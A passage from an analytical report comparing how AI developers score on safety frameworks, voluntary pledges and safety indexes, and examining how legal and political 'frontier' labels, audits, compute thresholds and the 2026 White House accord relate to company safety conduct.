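The seven companies outside the five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, for example, wrote nearly three pages on how it secures its models, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers could learn from these practices. They also suggest that companies with weaker models can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. The seven companies make up 58% of the sample, so they would lead on about 38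 criteria if scores had nothing to do with the label.

The authors also have a conflict of interest. They disclose that they worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, so that framework could be expected to do well on SaferAI's criteria. The finding doesn't depend on G42, though. Without it, the frontier companies score higher on governance in 18 of 30 pairs, which is still only a little more than half.

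### Sixteen signatories of the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws. Two authors separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

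OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, while Apple met four, or 13%. The average across the 16 companies was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each scored 67%, compared with 53% for IBM, the highest-scoring nonmember.

Companies pass one indicator by belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and most of those that passed did so through the Frontier Model Forum. Removing this indicator, which partly measures membership itself, reduces the members' lead only from 34 points to 32.

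Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed in the second, at 69% against 45%. But six of the seven first-round companies are the forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so early signing by itself probably explains little of the difference.

The study also shows how using a single list of promises distorts the scores of companies in different roles. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated audio and images. Companies that make no audio or image models passed these automatically. Apple makes both and met none of the four. If it had made neither, it would have met eight indicators instead of four without being any safer.

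The promise to guard model weights has the opposite effect, since companies that largely do not develop models scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, only because they count Palantir as 0% in the first figure and 100% in the second.

Small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, often because the commitments were vague. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children". The gap between forum members and the other companies is far too large to come from such disagreements.

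### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Frontier status seems to predict governance weakly in the first study and safety practice well in the second. Eight companies appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison.

| Company | Forum member | White House commitments | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 33% | 35% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 34% | 49% |
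| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | 77% | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 18% | 21% |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 21% | 15% |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | 16% | 23% |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 8% | 7% |

The two studies' overall results agree fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest in both, while Nvidia and Cohere are the bottom two, below every forum member. The studies differ substantially only on governance, where Nvidia moves ahead of Amazon, Meta and Google.

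The studies' results differ partly because they draw the line in different places. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the forum but not to the frontier five, so the White House study counts them as leading companies and the framework study counts them as outsiders. The label becomes a somewhat better guide if Stelling and colleagues' line is moved to match the forum's membership. Members would then score higher than non-members on governance in 24 of 36 pairs, or two thirds, compared with just over half for the frontier five.

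The studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues' indicators mostly cover companies' publicised work on their models, such as testing and reporting. Very few cover who inside the company has the power to stop a release. One of the closest is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, and Google was one of only two companies to pass it. Yet Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance in the framework study, where the criteria cover board oversight, risk officers and audits. Both results can be right, because a company can have a strong safety team without saying who makes the final decision.

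The groups outside the frontier also differ. Adobe, Apple and Salesforce signed the White House commitments, so comparing them with OpenAI is partly a comparison of software sellers with model developers. The framework study includes only companies that wrote a framework, so its non-frontier companies are unusually interested in the subject. It leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral, which are on Sexton's list of leading developers but had published no framework. Counting them as frontier companies with a score of zero would have made the frontier class look worse and more varied.

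The label therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to whether a company studies and reports on the dangers of its models, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone in the company can overrule the chief executive.

### Nine companies by home country

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a similar check on countries. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to existential safety (preventing a loss of control over very advanced AI). The experts graded against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

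| Home country | Companies and scores | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | 1.78 | 0.65–2.66 |
| China | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.47–0.88 |
| France | Mistral 0.33 | 0.33 | – |

The grades run from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The higher grades differ by region, since the top four companies are all American and no company from outside the United States scored above a D-. The institute concludes that poor safety is a global problem and not a regional one, because the three companies that failed come from three different regions. But it makes sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so the spread of failures across regions depends partly on which companies it chose to grade.

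About 47% of the variation in the nine companies' scores lies within countries and 53% between them. The average score is 1.27. The squared distances of the companies from that average add up to 5.72, and their squared distances from their own country's average add up to 2.68. The within-country share is the second sum divided by the first. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but counting it as British changes that share by only about one percentage point.

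A company's home country accounts for slightly more than half of the variation in scores. Almost all of the rest comes from differences among the American companies. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies.

Nine companies are too few for these percentages to be reliable. The nine scores can be divided into groups of five, three and one in 504 ways, and 37 of those separate the groups at least as sharply as the real countries do. A split this sharp would therefore occur by chance about 7% of the time. Removing xAI alone lowers the share of variation within countries from 47% to 20%, which makes home country look like a much better guide to a company's score. France's only score is Mistral's, so its average isn't evidence about French companies in general.

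The same method works for the companies in the framework study, divided into the frontier five and the rest. This split leaves 96% of the variation in governance scores within the two groups, but only 22% of the variation in risk identification scores. Whether a company is in the frontier five is therefore quite informative about its risk identification score but nearly useless for predicting its governance score.

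### What else separates the nine

The gap between countries, if real, may not be due to nationality. The five American companies are also the only ones of the nine with a published safety framework. The other four are known for open models, although some of the American companies have released open models too.

When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral was in effect arguing that a developer's duties should depend on its role, and the argument has some force. For example, a developer can't monitor people who run its models on their own computers. But releasing open models doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy, and Mistral got an F for both safety frameworks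 and governance. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high.

The companies' scores differ more by whether they answered the institute's questionnaire than by country. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Grouping the nine companies by whether they replied leaves 39% of the variation in scores within the groups, compared with 47% when they are grouped by country. Replying counts towards the grade, but only as one of the ten indicators in one area. It probably helped more by giving the experts evidence they could not find elsewhere. Companies that care about safety may also be more willing to reply, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

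National rules also affect the grades. The experts received a summary of Chinese AI regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the American practice of publishing voluntary policies. The institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. Shared credit for the same rules may be one reason these companies' scores are so close.

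The differences also vary by area of safety practice. The institute grades current harms separately, using safety tests of the models and records of real incidents. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the American companies average about 1.5 in this area and the Chinese companies about 1.4. For safety frameworks, the averages are about 1.9 and 0.5. Most of the national gap therefore comes from policies, governance and disclosure, and little of it from how the models behave.

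This doesn't prove that Chinese and American models are equally safe. The experts lowered the grades of several American companies because of lawsuits and scandals, which are more likely at a company with hundreds of millions of users. Still, anyone who judges how dangerous a company's products are by its overall grade would overestimate the difference between the two countries.

The companies are most alike on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine failed. Membership of a leading group does predict passing here, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind passed. The experts credited them mainly for their research and found that none had an explicit safety strategy.

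### What public documents cannot show

All three studies rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company that keeps its procedures private can score lower than a careless one that publishes well-written policies.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, named three internal councils with a role in overseeing safety. The next version replaced the names with a phrase about an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score. The councils may have lost their role or may still have it, and the new wording doesn't show which.

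A company's score can also overstate its safety practice. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the document in which companies usually report them. This did not affect xAI's score, because the study scores companies on what they promise, not on whether they follow through.

A promise may do little for safety even if the company keeps it. A framework earns credit for setting a threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, even if the threshold is so high that it will never apply, and for using outside auditors, even if they are friends of the management. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

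Security is the largest gap in what outsiders know about developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose it. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. A foreign government trying to steal a model may therefore know more about a developer's security than the researchers who grade it.

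The three studies also date from different times, so a company's place in one of them may no longer reflect what it does. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. Whitehead (December 2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. If other testers confirm this, it will support sorting developers by how they release their models. But testing a finished model can't show whether the company tested it before letting staff use it, or who would have stopped the release if the results had been bad.

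### Audits on both sides of a line

Researchers could settle much of this if auditors could examine companies both above and below a threshold, but the planned audits cover only those above it. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These audits can show how much frontier developers differ from one another, but not whether they are more careful as a group than other developers, because nobody will have audited the others.

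The audits would also need a common standard. Because an Illinois auditor will judge each company partly against its own framework, a company with a vague framework could pass easily while a company with a demanding one fails on a detail, and comparing the two results would reward vagueness. For the purpose of comparison, auditors should ask every company the same factual questions:

- How many people can copy the model's weights, and does the company log each copy?
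- Did the company finish its tests for dangerous abilities before staff began using the model widely?
- Has anyone other than the chief executive ever delayed or stopped a release?
- How long did the company take to fix the last serious flaw that an outsider reported?

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how the two were related.

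Auditors should also record each company's role, such as whether it trains its own models, publishes the weights or mainly builds products on other companies' models. Researchers could then group the same answers by legal class and by role, and compare how much variation remains within the groups. If much less remains when companies are grouped by role, the result would support Wang and colleagues' case for duties by role. If nearly all the variation remains either way, neither grouping predicts conduct well and officials would have to inspect companies individually. That result would also support the view that a legal class only identifies which companies to examine, provided the class is wide enough to include the careless ones.

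Even with perfect access, researchers would have too few frontier developers to detect small differences between classes reliably. Suppose audit scores vary as much as the governance scores in the framework study, where a typical company is about 13 points from the average. Comparing 12 companies above a threshold with 12 below would then reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. The frontier five led the others by five points on governance. Reliably detecting a gap that small would require about 100 companies on each side, but Epoch AI's list had only 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP. Repeating the audits every year would help separate lasting differences from temporary ones.

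Companies below a threshold have no duty to let auditors in, and most would probably refuse. To persuade them, officials could offer to publish only group averages, or pay for the audit and give the company a private report on its weaknesses. More careful companies would be more likely to volunteer, so the results would make companies below the threshold look better than they are. A legislature could avoid this bias by requiring a small random sample of these companies to take part.

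## How class labels affect company conduct and government policy

Companies with the same label often score very differently on safety, but the label may still change what each of them does. xAI, for example, could score badly and still be more careful than it would have been if nobody had treated it as a frontier developer. Scores from a single date can't settle this because they don't show how a company would have acted without the label.

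Lawmakers can attach legal duties to a class label, and governments can ask companies in that class for voluntary promises. Officials can test those companies' models before release, and researchers and journalists can compare the companies with one another. A company has a reason to stay out of a class that brings legal duties, but it may want to join one that brings government testing, since customers could take the testing as an endorsement.

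### Laws that follow the leaders

Lawmakers took most of the legal duties from what the leading companies were already doing. This may weaken the effect of those duties, which ought to be the strongest because a regulator can fine a company that ignores them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. Four measures appear in all nine: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. Bills close to industry practice became law, and the strictest state bills failed.

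Such laws probably change the leaders' conduct very little. They should matter more to a company that enters the class later without the leaders' habits. They leave the leaders free to change their commitments. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish and justify such a change, but not to keep the old promise.

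ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is a fair description of the three state laws but too strong for the EU, where providers of models with systemic risk must reduce those risks regardless of their earlier promises.

### Whose frontier the White House pledges meant

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. The promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. Eight more companies joined in September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues report that the White House then changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

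Suppose the industry's best model scores 40 on some benchmark and C's best scores 30. C then trains a model that scores 35. Under the July wording, C's promises don't cover this model, and C might never build one that they do cover. Under the September wording, the promises apply to the new model. The wording probably changed because the July text would have left most of the newcomers with nothing to do.

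A drawback of the September scope is that it identifies what is new for each company, which is a poor guide to what is new for the world. If A already has a model that scores 40, it can release another that scores 39 without being bound by either version of the promises, although that model is far more capable than C's.

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product, and made the same promises.

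### Twenty signatures in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Twenty companies have signed. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

All twelve companies are signatories, which leaves eight signatories without a framework. METR's separate list of signatories that had not published one includes only six, so it may be incomplete or date from another time. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) are on that list, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either in evidence gathered up to June 2026. Researchers count both companies' models among the world's leading ones, so neither company can plausibly claim that the pledge was not meant for it.

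Of the twelve published frameworks, nine state conditions under which the company would halt the deployment of a model, and eight state conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework includes neither. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments, gives Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to CSIS.

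### Six signatories in 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. They promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems
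- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The AI Responsibility Accord has no threshold and no definition of a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is worded as if on behalf of companies "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many more deploy them, and the law firm says it is unclear whether deployers will adopt the accord.

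Unlike the other five signatories, Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but it also trains models and is on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP. The six signatories are all the American companies on that list except Inflection. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the White House lunch but did not sign, are not on it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also names the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir among those who attended without signing.

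This match is probably a coincidence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the group forming without any criterion for membership. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Nvidia's place in the group is therefore due at least as much to Huang's part in the negotiations as to its models.

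Other government arrangements sort the same companies differently. All eight companies in this table have published a safety framework.

| Company | White House pledges of 2023 | US testing agreement by June 2026 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
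| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Only three companies appear in every column, so whether "frontier companies" have accepted an obligation depends on which list the speaker means.

The accord began with no penalties and no timetable. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted that it also left open who would choose the auditors and what standards they would apply. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the government still can't punish a company that misses them.

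### Who writes the rules for the class

Being a leading developer also gives a company influence over the policy that applies to it. For example, one signatory drafted the accord. CSIS finds that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, commented on each of the laws and codes it compares. Their advice is useful because few other people know how these models work, but it may also help explain why the rules resemble what those companies already do.

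The leading companies don't all want the same policy. In May 2026, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off a planned executive order on powerful new models, while OpenAI supported the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. President Trump signed an order in June that made testing voluntary. The May draft would not have created a licensing regime either, so the lobbying may have affected the order's timing more than its content.

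Cooperation within the class also carries legal risk. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

### What government testing offers

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first US testing agreements in 2024, which gave government researchers direct access to their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and that the two older agreements had been renegotiated by then.

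Testing can change a company's conduct because government experts may find a flaw that the company missed. The unpublished framework of August 2026 could also restrict a company's use of its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that models would reportedly stay in a high-security environment during the review of up to 30 days, and cites an Axios report that the company's own employees would have limited access to them. Companies often use new models internally for weeks before release, and neither the pledges nor the state laws require them to stop. If the government applies these restrictions, they will be one of the clearest cases of a label changing what a company does.

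One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that reportedly decide which closed models the framework covers. The reported exemption for open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, since they face one fewer hurdle. It could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models the government has examined. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they would be allowed to submit a model.

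Officials discussed the draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The article's source said only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing on the framework. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't change their conduct to meet it.

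### Promises that depend on rivals

Comparison with other companies can push a developer towards more safety or less. The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to encourage more. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is already affecting discussions inside companies, noting that more than half of them now answer its questionnaire. But he has an interest in that conclusion, and answering a questionnaire takes little effort. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index of telecommunications and technology companies, based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the index gave campaigners useful information, which doesn't show that companies behaved better.

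Some safety frameworks allow for weaker safeguards if other developers do less. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

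The three companies gave similar reasons. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. Google DeepMind argued that some protections help society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1% when every leading model has strong safeguards, 5% when one model lacks them and 5.5% when two do. The first company to drop its safeguards adds four percentage points to the risk, and the second adds half a point. If keeping strong safeguards means the second company loses a lot of business, it can argue with some justification that it is giving up a lot for a small benefit.

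The argument holds only if attackers would readily switch to the unprotected model, and they may not if it is weaker at the task they care about. It also means that one careless developer could lead several careful ones to loosen their safeguards. The clauses don't settle who counts as a rival, either. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind the leading closed models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. If such a release counts, a company could invoke the clause within months of reaching a new capability. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would then mean very little, since almost any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove.

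Anthropic's February 2026 policy made a company's position in the race matter even more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a rule, whether a developer pauses depends on its lead as well as on how dangerous its model is, so a developer with several close rivals would almost never have to pause.

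In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". These four companies have the highest overall grades in the institute's index. Only companies that have made pledges can weaken them, but these four had seemed the most willing to bind themselves, so the change is a reason to doubt that voluntary promises will hold when competition gets harder. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

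### Cause or selection

Companies that sign pledges tend to do more about safety than companies that don't. The pledge may cause this, or careful companies may be more willing to sign. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored much higher than the September group, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises. They also wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence for judging how well voluntary or mandatory AI policies work. Neither their study nor the CSIS comparison measures what companies did before and after signing, so neither can separate the two explanations.

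The Seoul pledge has the strongest circumstantial evidence of having changed company conduct. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and its December 2025 comparison covers twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI had started theirs before Seoul, but the pledge called for a specific document and may well have prompted Naver, G42 or Cohere to write one, since they had less reason to write about catastrophic risk on their own. However, the European Commission received the final Code of Practice in July 2025 and California enacted SB 53 that September, and both call for a safety framework. A company that published one late in 2025 could have been preparing for either.

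A better test would compare signatories over time with similar companies that never signed. Researchers could apply Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators to what each company had published by June 2023, just before the first pledges, and again to what it had published by the end of 2024. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 30% to 53% and the others' from 20% to 38%. Of the signatories' 23-point gain, 18 points would probably have come anyway, leaving 5 for the pledge. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of points. The estimate would also leave out any improvement that signatories caused in other companies by setting an example, and higher scores could reflect better publicity rather than better practice.

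The 2026 accord allows a small version of this test. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, so researchers can compare them with the signatories after the deadlines pass. They would need to know which companies already had an outside auditor and a board committee before 29 September, because many developers had internal safety teams well before the accord. With only six signatories and two non-signatories, a statistical test would be of little use. Researchers would learn more from studying xAI closely than from comparing averages, since it had the weakest safety record of the signatories in the July index and was probably the least likely to make these changes unprompted.

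### Staying below a line

Legal thresholds might instead lead developers to keep models small to avoid duties. Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold, but a developer might use any of them just to save money, so using one wouldn't prove an intent to avoid duties.

Smaller developers just above a compute threshold are the most likely to cut a training run to avoid it, because they give up the least performance. Under the invented scaling law used earlier, in which loss falls about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer that cuts a run from 1.1×10^25 to 9.9×10^24 FLOP falls below the EU's presumption threshold and raises its model's loss by only about half a percent. Cutting a run from 5×10^26 to just under 10^26 FLOP raises the loss by about 8%, a serious handicap against rivals. Avoidance is less useful in the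 American states, because a company that has already trained one frontier model stays in the class whatever it trains next.

Economists look for tax avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a tax threshold, and the same method would work for training compute thresholds. If developers ignore a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about as many models should fall between 8×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as between 10^25 and 1.25×10^25, because each range spans a factor of 1.25. Suppose researchers found ten models in the lower range and two in the upper one. If each model were equally likely to fall in either range, ten or more of the twelve would fall in the lower range only about 2% of the time.

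Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether developers are keeping models just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's figures for models without published compute are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the width of either range being compared, so the European Commission would have to use the developers' own numbers. It could also ask for the plans they drew up before training. If those plans showed that a company had cut a run from 1.2×10^25 to 9.8×10^24 operations after its lawyers read the AI Act, that would be much better evidence than any count of models near the threshold.
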